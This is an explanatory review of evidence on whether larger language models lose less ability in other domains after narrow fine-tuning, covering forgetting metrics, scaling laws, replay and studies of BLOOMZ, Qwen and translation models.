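# Does scale reduce negative cross-domain transfer after narrow fine-tuning of language models? Evidence and competing explanations

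## Narrow fine-tuning and how its effect on other domains is measured

Narrow fine-tuning means further training an existing language model on data from a single domain or task, such as contracts, medical notes or Python code. Organisations do it because it costs far less than training a new model and usually improves results in the chosen domain. However, the tuned model often does worse than before on tasks the new data did not cover. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting or, when they focus on the effect of the new training, negative cross-domain transfer. Language models range from millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to hundreds of billions or more, so anyone choosing a model to fine-tune has reason to ask whether larger models lose less of their ability in other domains.

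In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, for example, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 1,501 questions from the American bar examination, each with a worked explanation. The model's score on other bar questions rose from 49.7% to 73.0%, while its score on short programming problems, graded by running the generated code, fell from 60.1% to 45.4%.

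### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters on a very large and varied body of text to raise the probability of the correct next token. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of text. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pre-trained their largest model on 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on between 300,000 and 30 million. The base model is the model just before the fine-tuning under study. It may have had other training since pre-training, as the Qwen model above had in following instructions generally.

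The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, and it has a large effect on forgetting. Joshi and colleagues also trained the seven-billion-parameter model to call software tools. The base model averaged 65.0% on six general tests. After training at a learning rate of 0.00001, it averaged 63.5% on those tests and scored 66.3% on the new task. At 0.00005, with batches of examples four times as large, it averaged 54.3% and scored 67.4%. The second setting raised the new-task score by about one point compared with the first but lowered the general average by about nine, so a difference between two models may be due mostly to their training settings rather than their size.

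In full fine-tuning every parameter can change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic. A layer that used to compute Wx + b computes this instead:

(W + γBA)x + b

W is the frozen d₂ × d₁ matrix, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. A is r × d₁ and B is d₂ × r, where the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B, which together contain r(d₁ + d₂) numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

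The evidence is mixed on whether training fewer parameters reduces forgetting. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, found that low LoRA ranks preserved more of a model's general abilities but gave smaller gains in the training domain. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text and found that it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning method can affect forgetting, a fair comparison between model sizes needs the same method at every size.

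### Loss and perplexity

Many of the studies score models by loss. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, and its unit is the nat. Lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

PPL = exp(loss)

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists both loss and perplexity for Pythia-160M, a small open model, at two early points in its pre-training. A loss of 5.432 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 228.5, and a loss of 4.707 nats to a perplexity of 110.7. At a perplexity of 110.7, the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 111 tokens. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities, so when the loss fell by 0.725 nats, the perplexity fell by a factor of e^0.725, or slightly more than two. A modest change in loss can therefore look large when an author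 reports it as perplexity.

Both figures depend on the text as well as the model, because some kinds of writing are more predictable than others. The figures also depend on how a model family divides text into tokens, so models from two families with the same loss may not predict the text equally well.

### The four scores

To measure the effect of narrow fine-tuning, the tester scores both the base model and the fine-tuned model on the source domain (the one that supplied the training data) and on at least one other domain. The following table shows these scores for the bar examination case, as percentages of correct answers.

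| | Source domain: bar examination | Other domain: code |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 73.0 | 45.4 |

The change down the left-hand column is the model's gain from training, and the change down the right-hand column is the harm. The gain is partly recall, since many of the test questions are rewordings of training questions, as Joshi and colleagues point out. The difference along the bottom row compares the two domains after training, so it mixes the effect of training with any difference that existed before.

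Forgetting is the change down the right-hand column. In terms of loss:

forgetting = fine-tuned model's loss on the other domain − base model's loss on the other domain

A positive result means harm. For accuracy, the subtraction is reversed so that harm is still positive, and in the table above it is 14.7 percentage points. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) apply the formula to several other domains and average the results. Forgetting in their 410-million-parameter Pythia model was 0.043 nats after training on mathematics and 0.657 nats after training on Korean, equivalent to perplexity increases of about 4% and 93%. Bethune and colleagues use a fresh sample of the pre-training text as the other domain, so forgetting is the rise in the model's pre-training loss.

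Measured forgetting can also be negative, because training in one domain sometimes improves performance in another. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to tune a three-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of nine datasets, then tested each version on the other datasets. Tuning on code raised the score on school mathematics problems from 9.8% to 19.2%, but tuning on mathematics slightly lowered the score on code, from 21.6% to 20.5%. Tuning on mathematics also lowered the score for judging the sentiment of product reviews from 63.6% to 46.1%.

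### The transfer penalty

The transfer penalty compares the two scores in the bottom row:

transfer penalty = PPL(other) / PPL(source) − 1, both for the fine-tuned model

The term comes from *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (Al-Zuraiqi, 2026), which describes a method of training a block of a model's layers separately and then inserting it into a full model. An adapted GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a perplexity of 558.1 on the source domain and 732.9 on the other domain. The published penalty of 31.3% is the percentage increase from the first figure to the second.

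An invented example shows how far the penalty and forgetting can part. The entries are losses, with perplexities in brackets.

| | Source domain | Other domain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 (20.1) | 3.5 (33.1) |
| Fine-tuned model | 2.5 (12.2) | 3.5 (33.1) |

The loss on the other domain has not changed, so forgetting is zero. But the penalty, which is the ratio of the two perplexities minus one, rises from about 65% before training to about 172% after it, entirely because the model improved on the source domain. A reader who saw only the penalties would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had done serious damage.

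A little algebra explains the result. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of perplexities into a difference of losses, and that difference splits into three parts:

ln(1 + penalty) = base model's gap between the domains + gain on the source domain + forgetting

The gap is the base model's loss on the other domain minus its loss on the source domain, and the gain is the fall in source loss during training. In the example, the gap is 0.5, the gain is 0.5 and the third part is 0. They add up to 1.0, and e^1.0 − 1 is 172%. Only the third part is harm to the other domain, because the gap existed before training and the gain is the intended result of training.

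The formula can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making forgetting look like a benefit. Suppose training goes badly, and the same base model ends with a loss of 4.5 on the source domain and 4.0 on the other. It is now worse at both, and forgetting is 0.5 nats, yet the penalty is −39%. Ruling this out requires the base model's scores on the same two test sets, which Al-Zuraiqi's cross-domain table doesn't include. The omission matters most for the 20-billion-parameter model, which scored better outside its training domain than inside it.

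The penalty directly measures how uneven a tuned model's performance is, which may be useful to someone who has to deploy the model on mixed work. It does not show whether fine-tuning caused the unevenness.

### Choices that change the answer

The size of the loss depends on whether it is reported in percentage points or as a percentage of the base model's score. Thede and colleagues use the second measure, so the fall in code from 60.1% to 45.4% is a loss of about 24%, which passes their 20% threshold for "catastrophic". The choice matters when the models differ in size, because larger ones usually start from higher scores. A ten-point drop is a 12.5% loss from a score of 80 but a 25% loss from a score of 40. A model that starts close to chance has little room for its score to fall and can look stable for that reason alone.

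The choice of which other domain to test matters at least as much. Joshi and colleagues repeated the bar examination experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, which has about twice as many parameters, choosing for each model the settings that best balanced gain against retention. This time the code score rose, from 63.9% to 70.9%. That result alone would suggest that the larger model avoids negative transfer, but on a test of competition mathematics it fell by 19.6 points, almost the same as the smaller model's drop of 19.4.

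The measured effect also depends on the format of the test. After training in law, the seven-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed (71.8% before, 71.6% after), but its scores fell sharply on tests that required it to write code or a mathematical solution. The model may have lost some of the underlying ability, or it may only have become worse at producing a usable answer. Joshi and colleagues leave this open and suggest testing the same abilities in both formats.

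Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Kalajdzievski tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 6,400 general instruction examples and gave it a multiple-choice reasoning test before and after. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model gave the same answer as the base model on just 67.2% of the questions. Kalajdzievski therefore proposes measuring forgetting as the tuned model's loss when the base model's predictions are treated as the correct answers. This measure detects changes that gains elsewhere would cancel out in an average. It also counts harmless changes, such as a wrong answer that becomes right, so it is better for detecting that a model has changed than for judging whether it has become worse.

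### Two meanings of scale

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in a model or the amount of data used to pre-train it. The two usually increase together. In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model had 41 million parameters and was pre-trained on 5.1 billion tokens, while the largest had 1.27 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 100 billion tokens. A difference between those two models could come from either the parameter count or the amount of data.

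Marek and colleagues separated the effects of model size and the amount of pre-training. When they pre-trained models of different sizes to the same loss and then fine-tuned them, the larger ones forgot less. When they kept the size at six million parameters and extended the pre-training, forgetting increased. So, at least in small models, the two kinds of scale can have opposite effects on forgetting. Here, "scale" means the number of parameters unless otherwise stated.

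Published studies disagree on whether scale in that sense protects a model. Bethune and colleagues found that larger models lose less across the five sizes they tested, and Marek and colleagues found the same at equal pre-training loss. Thede and colleagues concluded that size is not a reliable guide after testing seven models of between 4 billion and 80 billion parameters, tuned on mixtures of general data with legal or medical data. *RL's Razor* (2025) likewise reports that the trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old ones stayed the same at every size tested.

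The remaining answer, that larger models forget more, rests largely on a 2023 study by Yun Luo and colleagues. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) summarises it as showing that forgetting intensified as models grew from one billion to seven billion parameters, and Kalajdzievski and *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describe it the same way. *RL's Razor* cites the same study for the opposite claim, that forgetting diminishes as models grow.

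## The case that larger models lose less

The claim that larger pre-trained models forget less comes mainly from Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, with one small test of language models in an appendix. Papers on language models still cite the work for the general claim, so the kind of forgetting it measured and the networks it tested matter.

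### The forgetting frontier

In their main experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks. Task A was to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and Task B was to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They started with networks already trained to classify ImageNet21k, a collection of about 14 million images. They fine-tuned each network on Task A, then on Task B, and measured how far its accuracy on Task A fell during the second stage.

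A single pair of scores would depend on the learning rate and the length of training on Task B. A low learning rate or an early stop preserves Task A accuracy, but the network then learns less of Task B. So they repeated the Task B stage at several learning rates, recorded both accuracies at successive steps and plotted each pair as a point. The outer edge of the points, which they call the forgetting frontier, shows the best Task B accuracy a network can reach for each level of Task A accuracy it keeps. If a large network's frontier lies beyond a small one's, the large network can reach higher Task B accuracy at any given level of Task A accuracy, and the result does not depend on one learning rate that happened to suit one size.

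By this measure, size helped a great deal. Vision transformers read an image as a sequence of patches, much as language models read tokens. One with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on Task A while learning Task B, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. The frontier also improved with size in ResNets, an older type of image network, between 14.0 million and 62.6 million parameters. In earlier work on similar tasks, a small ResNet without any protection lost close to 40%, and replaying old examples cut the loss to 5%.

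Two features of the main test made forgetting less likely. Each task had its own output layer, so training on Task B could not overwrite the layer that produced the Task A labels. The photographs also resembled those in ImageNet21k. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore ran a version in which both tasks shared one output layer. In this version, for example, the network learned to label dolphins as aquatic mammals and later had to learn the same label for whales. They also ran tests with images less like those in ImageNet21k, including house numbers and clip art. Larger networks did better in these tests too, though the pattern was less regular for the smaller ResNets.

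For the additional datasets, the best average error over the two tasks fell as a power of the number of parameters. For vision transformers, the exponent ranged from −0.31 on house numbers to −0.99 on flowers, so doubling the number of parameters cut the error by about 19% and 50% respectively. This average is a weaker measure of forgetting than the frontier because it also falls when a network simply learns both tasks better.

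### Size helped only pre-trained networks

Larger networks also started out more accurate on Task A, which alone might have explained why they forgot less. To check, Ramasesh and colleagues compared pre-trained ResNets with ResNets trained from scratch. They stopped training the pre-trained networks on Task A early, so that both kinds began Task B with the same Task A accuracy. The pre-trained networks still forgot much less, and the larger ones forgot least. Among the networks trained from scratch, the trade-off between Task A and Task B accuracy was almost the same at every size.

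Extra parameters therefore gave no visible protection against forgetting unless the network had first been pre-trained on a large and varied dataset. The difference in forgetting between networks with and without pre-training is harder to interpret, because those without it needed 15,000 steps on each task and the pre-trained ones needed 500 or fewer. Longer training on Task B could account for some of the extra forgetting, but it could not explain why size made no difference among networks that had all trained for 15,000 steps.

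More pre-training also helped. Ramasesh and colleagues compared copies of one vision transformer saved at five points between 50,000 and 250,000 steps of pre-training. The later copies had better frontiers, and they found no case in which further pre-training made forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues found the reverse in a six-million-parameter language model, so a result from image classifiers may not carry over to text. Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that larger pre-trained networks forget less partly because they keep their representations of different classes further apart.

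### Loss of the pre-training task itself

The figures so far measure how much of one fine-tuning task a network forgot while learning another. People who fine-tune a language model usually care more about whether it forgets what it learned in pre-training. In an appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues report how well their networks did on ImageNet21k before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly, for all three vision transformers and the smallest and largest ResNets.

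| Network | Before fine-tuning | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 5.7M | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Vision transformer, 19.6M | 37.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| Vision transformer, 86.7M | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| ResNet, 14.0M | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.01 |
| ResNet, 62.6M | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

The largest vision transformer lost under 0.5% on Task A in the main experiment, but here it lost about a tenth of its pre-training accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 and more than a third after training on house numbers. Ramasesh and colleagues had thought such a large pre-training set might keep the drop minimal, but they report that it did not.

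Larger vision transformers still kept more of their original accuracy after training on house numbers. The three models kept 3%, 21% and 63%, from smallest to largest. In percentage points, though, the middle model lost more than the smallest (29 against 26), because the smallest started with lower accuracy. The ResNets lost nearly all their original accuracy at every size. The largest ResNet ended with a lower score than the smallest vision transformer, so architecture mattered more than size in this test.

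### The first test on language models

Ramasesh and colleagues call their language experiment preliminary. They took models with between 57 million and 8.6 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, all pre-trained on web text. They fine-tuned each one for 1,500 steps on IMDb film reviews and then for 10,000 steps on English Wikipedia. They made the Wikipedia stage longer to bring out forgetting, because the models were fairly robust. They scored each model by the share of next tokens it predicted correctly in each kind of text, and the best joint score improved with model size.

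This is weak evidence. A larger model predicts both reviews and encyclopaedia articles better from the start, so its best joint score would be higher even if it lost as much in the second stage as a smaller model. The pre-training data probably contained a lot of similar text, which would make the two stages an easy test. The improvement also did not follow the steep power law seen in the main image experiment. Finally, the language experiment has no equivalent of the ImageNet21k table, so it does not show how much general ability the language models lost.

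### A scaling law for forgetting in language models

Bethune and colleagues measured that loss directly and provide the most systematic evidence that larger language models forget less. They pre-trained five models, all similar in design to GPT-2, with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned every parameter of each model on text from one of twelve domains, including arXiv papers, mathematics exercises, company emails, computer code, court opinions and parliamentary debates. For each domain they used five amounts of text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens.

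They also tried replay, mixing some of the original pre-training data into the fine-tuning data at shares of 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. Combining five model sizes, five amounts of text, five replay levels and twelve domains gave 1,500 runs.

Every run lasted 12,000 steps, long enough for the model to start memorising its small training set. When that happens, the loss on unseen text from the same domain stops falling and begins to rise. Bethune and colleagues scored each model at the lowest point of that curve, which is where a sensible user would stop. Forgetting was the rise in pre-training loss up to then, and they fitted it with this formula:

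forgetting = A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens available, and p is the replayed share (0.01 for 1% replay). The other five letters are positive constants fitted separately for each domain. The exponent α sets how quickly forgetting falls as the model grows, and β sets how quickly it rises with more fine-tuning text. B measures how much replay helps. E is a floor that does not depend on model size.

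For arXiv papers the constants are A = 1523, α = 0.74, β = 0.30, B = 544 and E = 0.06. Take 9 million tokens of papers, no replay and the 41-million-parameter model:

- D^β = 9,000,000^0.30 ≈ 122
- N^α = 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 430,000
- forgetting ≈ 1523 × 122 / 430,000 + 0.06 ≈ 0.43 + 0.06 = 0.49 nats

With 1.27 billion parameters, N^α is about 5.46 million, and the result is 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 nats. Perplexity on general text rises by about 64% for the smaller model and about 10% for the larger one.

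These calculations use plain counts of parameters and tokens, as the formula's constants require. With both quantities in millions, the formula would give the small model a rise in loss of almost 190 nats. That is implausible, because a model that guessed evenly among all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of only about 10.4 nats.

By the same formula, doubling the parameters cuts the part of predicted forgetting above the floor by about 40% for arXiv papers, while doubling the text raises it by about 23%. A model about two and a half times as large could therefore train on ten times as much text with the same predicted forgetting.

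The benefit of size varies widely between domains. The table shows the forgetting, in nats, predicted by each domain's published constants for 9 million tokens.

| Fine-tuning text | 41M, no replay | 1.27B, no replay | 41M, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| arXiv papers | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Court opinions | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
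| English Wikipedia | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics exercises, which differ greatly from the general web text used in pre-training, does the most harm, and model size matters most in this case. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia does little damage to a model of any size.

At 1.27 billion parameters, most of the remaining forgetting in these domains is the floor E, or close to it. Bethune and colleagues attribute the floor to the learning rate. Pre-training ended at a very low rate, which helps a model settle, and fine-tuning then raised it again. They argue that the increase would raise the loss somewhat even if fine-tuning used only pre-training data. If so, a larger model would not remove the floor, but a gentler learning-rate schedule might.

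### Replay as a substitute for size

In the formula, replay has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by 1 + Bp. With p = 0.01 and B = 544, that factor is 6.44, so a 41-million-parameter model trained on arXiv papers with 1% replay should forget about as much as a 264-million-parameter model trained without it. The smaller model's predicted rise in loss drops from 0.49 nats to about 0.17. For mathematics exercises, 1% replay reduces the small model's forgetting more than a thirtyfold increase in size does.

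Replay also requires little old text. In one run by Bethune and colleagues, the 41-million-parameter model reached its best point after about 1,800 steps, having trained on only about 600,000 replayed tokens. Replay hardly changed the loss on the new domain, and a little replay sometimes lowered it when the fine-tuning set was small. When they limited the old text available for replay, a small pool was enough for short runs. In long runs, the same passages were repeated so often that the model began to memorise them, and general loss rose again.

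A team that still has the pre-training data can therefore usually protect against forgetting more cheaply with replay than with a larger model. But many teams fine-tune models whose pre-training data they cannot obtain, so the effect of size on its own still matters to them. The replayed text also came from the same collection as the text used to measure forgetting, so the experiment does not show how well replay protects abilities that the replayed sample leaves out.

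### How far the scaling law can be trusted

The main weakness of Bethune and colleagues' size comparison is that they fine-tuned the two largest models, with 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters, at about a third of the learning rate they used for the three smaller ones. They set each model's fine-tuning rate at one thirtieth of its highest pre-training rate, which was 0.001 for the smaller models and 0.0003 for the larger ones. A lower rate usually means less forgetting, so part of the larger models' advantage may come from the learning rate rather than from size.

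The difference in learning rate probably does not account for most of the decline with model size. The three smaller models shared a learning rate, and for them the arXiv formula gives a fall from 0.49 nats at 41 million parameters to 0.15 at 334 million. That is most of the total decline, although the formula's constants come from a fit to all five sizes. Bethune and colleagues also fitted the law using only the three smaller models and at most 3 million tokens. This fit predicted results for the two larger models at 9 million and 30 million tokens with an average error of 0.83%.

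The 0.83% error is measured against the whole pre-training loss, of which forgetting is only a small part, so it makes the predictions of forgetting look more accurate than they are. If the loss were 3 nats, an error of 0.83% would be about 0.025 nats, compared with predicted forgetting of 0.09 nats at the largest size. The test supports the general downward trend, but it is too coarse to rule out a modest contribution from the learning rate.

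The length of fine-tuning, as well as the amount of pre-training text, may have changed with model size. Bethune and colleagues stopped each run at its own best point, so models of different sizes may have trained for different numbers of steps. That difference, rather than size itself, could explain why larger models lost less. The law is best read as describing what happens when a developer scales up in the usual way and stops each model at its best point.

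On arXiv papers, the smaller models lost as much as 80% of the progress they had made in pre-training, and the larger ones lost a much smaller share. But each unit of progress had taken far more computing time in the larger models, and Bethune and colleagues calculate that forgetting wasted more computing time in them.

### Counting the questions a model loses

The largest model in those experiments is small by current standards. Most of the evidence on larger models comes from models that companies and research groups have released, usually in both original and tuned versions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* compares nearly 30 such pairs on a wide range of tests.

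It measures forgetting one question at a time. A question counts as lost if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened. Counting the two separately keeps gains from cancelling out losses, as they would in an average.

Guessing complicates the count. On a multiple-choice test, a model may guess correctly the first time and wrongly the second without having forgotten anything. Two models that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would appear to show 25% forgetting. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it got right by luck is then

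lucky answers = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

The expected number of false losses is the share of lucky answers before training multiplied by the share of wrong answers after it. The corrected figure is the raw count minus this number, or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right. The raw loss is 10%. The model got 20% wrong before training, which implies lucky guesses on 20/3, or about 6.7%, of the questions. About 30% of those guesses would be wrong the second time, which is 2% of the test, so the corrected loss is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% in its version of this example, but its formula gives 8%.) Lucky guesses also can't be forgotten, so the most the model could forget is 80% minus 6.7%, or about 73% of the test.

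The correction is approximate because real models do not guess evenly. As a check, the study also counted only changes that appeared consistently across repeated runs, and this stricter measure gave much the same results.

### Released models of different sizes

The table shows corrected forgetting, as a percentage of all questions, in five groups of Qwen2.5 models. The figures come from *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*.

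| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set of reasoning examples (s1.1) | | 7.7 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Large set of code-reasoning examples | | 17.7 | 14.9 | |
| Continued pre-training on code | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| General instruction tuning | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Instruction tuning of the code models | 13.0 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 8.4 |

The s1.1 models, which were trained to write out their reasoning, give the clearest support for the claim. Forgetting halved between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The largest model lost least overall even though it also improved most in the area of its training. On mathematics problems that require a written solution, it gained 32.2% of the questions, compared with 14.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

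The trend almost disappears in continued pre-training on code, which is closer to narrow fine-tuning as many organisations practise it, though on a far larger scale. Forgetting rose slightly between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, then fell at 32 billion. According to the paper, larger models forget less in this group, but the totals barely support that claim.

The statement fits better if forgetting is divided by the ceiling, which gives the share of its original correct answers that each model lost. By this measure, the code models lost about 13%, 13%, 11% and 9%, from smallest to largest. The larger models lost about as many correct answers as the smaller ones but had more to start with.

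Some of the measured loss comes from how the models formatted their answers. Models tuned on code reasoning sometimes put their answers inside Python code, or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. When the study used a second language model to recover these answers, some of the extreme results disappeared, but the overall trends remained.

The models also chose their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed between runs even without training. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, showed 1.3% forgetting even though its training seems to have left it largely unchanged. Differences of about one percentage point between sizes are therefore weak evidence, but the fall from 7.7% to 3.9% is well beyond that.

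These comparisons hold the model family and the testing method fixed. The models' developers chose the training data and settings for their own purposes, and may not have used the same settings at every size. The study found no single factor, including size, that explained the results for models trained on large reasoning datasets.

### Translation into languages outside the training set

Researchers who do the fine-tuning themselves can keep more of the conditions the same. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) trained models to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested them on language combinations left out of the training. They used 117,000 sentence pairs in one set of experiments and 54 million in another.

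One study compared Qwen2.5 at 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and M2M-124, a model built only for translation, at 0.2 billion and 0.6 billion. Within each family, both sizes were fully fine-tuned on the same sentences, with the language specified in the same way. The larger model forgot less in both families, and forgetting increased with the amount of training data at every size.

After training on the 54 million pairs, for example, the smaller M2M-124 got worse at translating directly between Javanese, Malay and Tagalog, which it had seen only alongside English. Its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell from 60.5 to 53.0. The larger M2M-124 improved on the same directions, but it also failed badly when translating into Indonesian, a language missing from the training data.

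That failure had more to do with how the model received its instructions than with its size. M2M-124 uses a special token to indicate the target language, whereas Qwen2.5 follows an ordinary written request. Liu and Niehues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model both ways and tested it on translation into Indonesian. Its average COMET score rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with written requests but fell to 60.9 with special tokens.

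A larger model can also fail for a similar reason. After Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was trained with LoRA on the smaller dataset, its score on unseen combinations fell from 63.8 to 57.2. Only 22% of its output was in the requested language. When Liu and Niehues wrote the training and test instructions in the target language instead of English, the score rose to 70.9. The model could still translate these combinations, and the English-centred training had mainly disrupted its choice of language.

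### The same recipe at 4 billion and 12 billion parameters

Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *EnSiTa*, studied translation between English, Sinhala and Tamil. In one comparison, they fine-tuned the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of TranslateGemma, a Gemma 3 model that Google had already trained for translation. They trained both on government documents with the same light LoRA recipe, then tested them on FLORES+, a general translation benchmark. The smaller model's score fell by about 3 points on chrF++, a 100-point scale that measures how closely a translation matches a reference text, while the larger model's score did not fall.

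Because the data and the recipe are both fixed, this comparison is cleaner than the released models allow, but it covers only two sizes and one training domain. The smaller model also got worse at some of the material it had trained on. Its score for translating government documents from English into Tamil fell from 39.1 to 29.8, while the 12-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on government documents, averaged over all six translation directions. The smaller model's loss on FLORES+ may therefore have come from a recipe that suited it badly rather than from learning something new. Drawing a forgetting frontier for each model from several learning rates would help separate the two explanations.

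A smaller model in the same study seemed not to forget at all. Gemma 3 1B, a general-purpose model, could hardly translate these languages before fine-tuning, and its FLORES+ score rose with additional training data from every domain, including the Bible. NLLB-600M, a translation model with only 600 million parameters, was much better at the start but lost 7.2 points on FLORES+ when its Bible training data grew from 1,000 to 25,000 sentence pairs. Ranathunga and colleagues conclude that forgetting affects models that are already competent.

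## The case that size gives no reliable protection

If forgetting mainly affects models that are already competent, larger models have more to forget. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported that larger models lost more, among models of about one to seven billion parameters. However, much of that trend comes from the scoring method, and the better evidence against relying on size comes from work published in 2025 and 2026.

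### Forgetting in the BLOOMZ models

Luo and colleagues worked mainly with BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models already tuned to follow instructions. They trained the versions with 1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters on five writing tasks in turn. The tasks were to simplify a text, reply to someone in a stated emotional state, write a question that a passage answers, explain why two sentences are unrelated, and write a headline. They used 100,000 training examples, three passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.00002 at every size.

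After each task, they tested the model on domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, none of which the five tasks taught directly. Their forgetting score is the average of this quantity over the five stages and over the tests in each group:

(initial score − later score) / initial score

This measure is therefore a share of the initial score. Because it includes the milder losses after the early tasks, it is lower than the loss at the end of the sequence. The table gives the results for domain knowledge, measured with MMLU. The scores before and after are percentages of correct answers.

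| BLOOMZ size | Before | After the fifth task | Points lost | Published forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.19 | 23.84 | 3.35 | 9.54% |
| 1.7B | 28.72 | 24.52 | 4.20 | 10.72% |
| 3B | 30.04 | 24.29 | 5.75 | 14.63% |
| 7.1B | 33.08 | 25.61 | 7.47 | 18.37% |

Forgetting rises steadily with size, but all four models finished within about a point of 25%, the score expected from guessing on a test with four options. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models probably forgot more because they started with higher scores and so had further to fall.

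### How headroom distorts the comparison

Headroom is the distance a score can fall before it reaches chance, or rise before it reaches the maximum. Suppose a small model scores 30% on a four-option test and a large one scores 60%, and fine-tuning brings both down to chance, which is 25%.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 60% |
| After | 25% | 25% |
| Points lost | 5 | 35 |
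| Share of initial score lost | 17% | 58% |
| Share of above-chance skill lost | 100% | 100% |

The last row makes the same assumption about guessing as *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/4. Solving for s before and after training gives

share of above-chance skill lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

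Measured in points lost, the large model seems to have forgotten seven times as much as the small one. Dividing by the initial score narrows the gap but does not close it, because the initial score includes correct guesses that neither model can lose. Only the last row shows that both models ended up scoring no better than guessing.

The usual measures can even rank the models in the wrong order. If the large model had fallen only to 40%, it would have lost 20 points, or a third of its initial score, and would still look worse than the small model by both measures. But it would have kept 43% of its above-chance skill, compared with none for the small model.

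The corrected measure becomes unstable when a model starts close to chance. BLOOMZ-1.1B, the smallest model, began only 2.19 points above the 25% chance level on domain knowledge, so a one-point change in its score would equal almost half of its measured skill. The domain-knowledge results, which later papers usually quote, are therefore weak evidence of which model forgot more.

Reading comprehension gives a fairer comparison because every model began well above chance. Luo and colleagues measured it with RACE, a set of school exam questions that also have four options. The last two columns are calculated from the models' scores before the first task and after the fifth.

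| BLOOMZ size | Before | After | Points lost | Share of initial score lost | Share of above-chance skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 36.77 | 27.28 | 9.49 | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7B | 42.65 | 30.09 | 12.56 | 29% | 71% |
| 3B | 48.29 | 31.38 | 16.91 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 48.79 | 33.05 | 15.74 | 32% | 66% |

The smallest model did best when losses are measured in points, but worst when they are measured as a share of above-chance skill. The reasoning group mixes tests with two, four and five options, so guessing would average about 37%. Against that baseline, the four models, from smallest to largest, lost roughly 50%, 29%, 47% and 44% of their above-chance skill, with no consistent trend by size.

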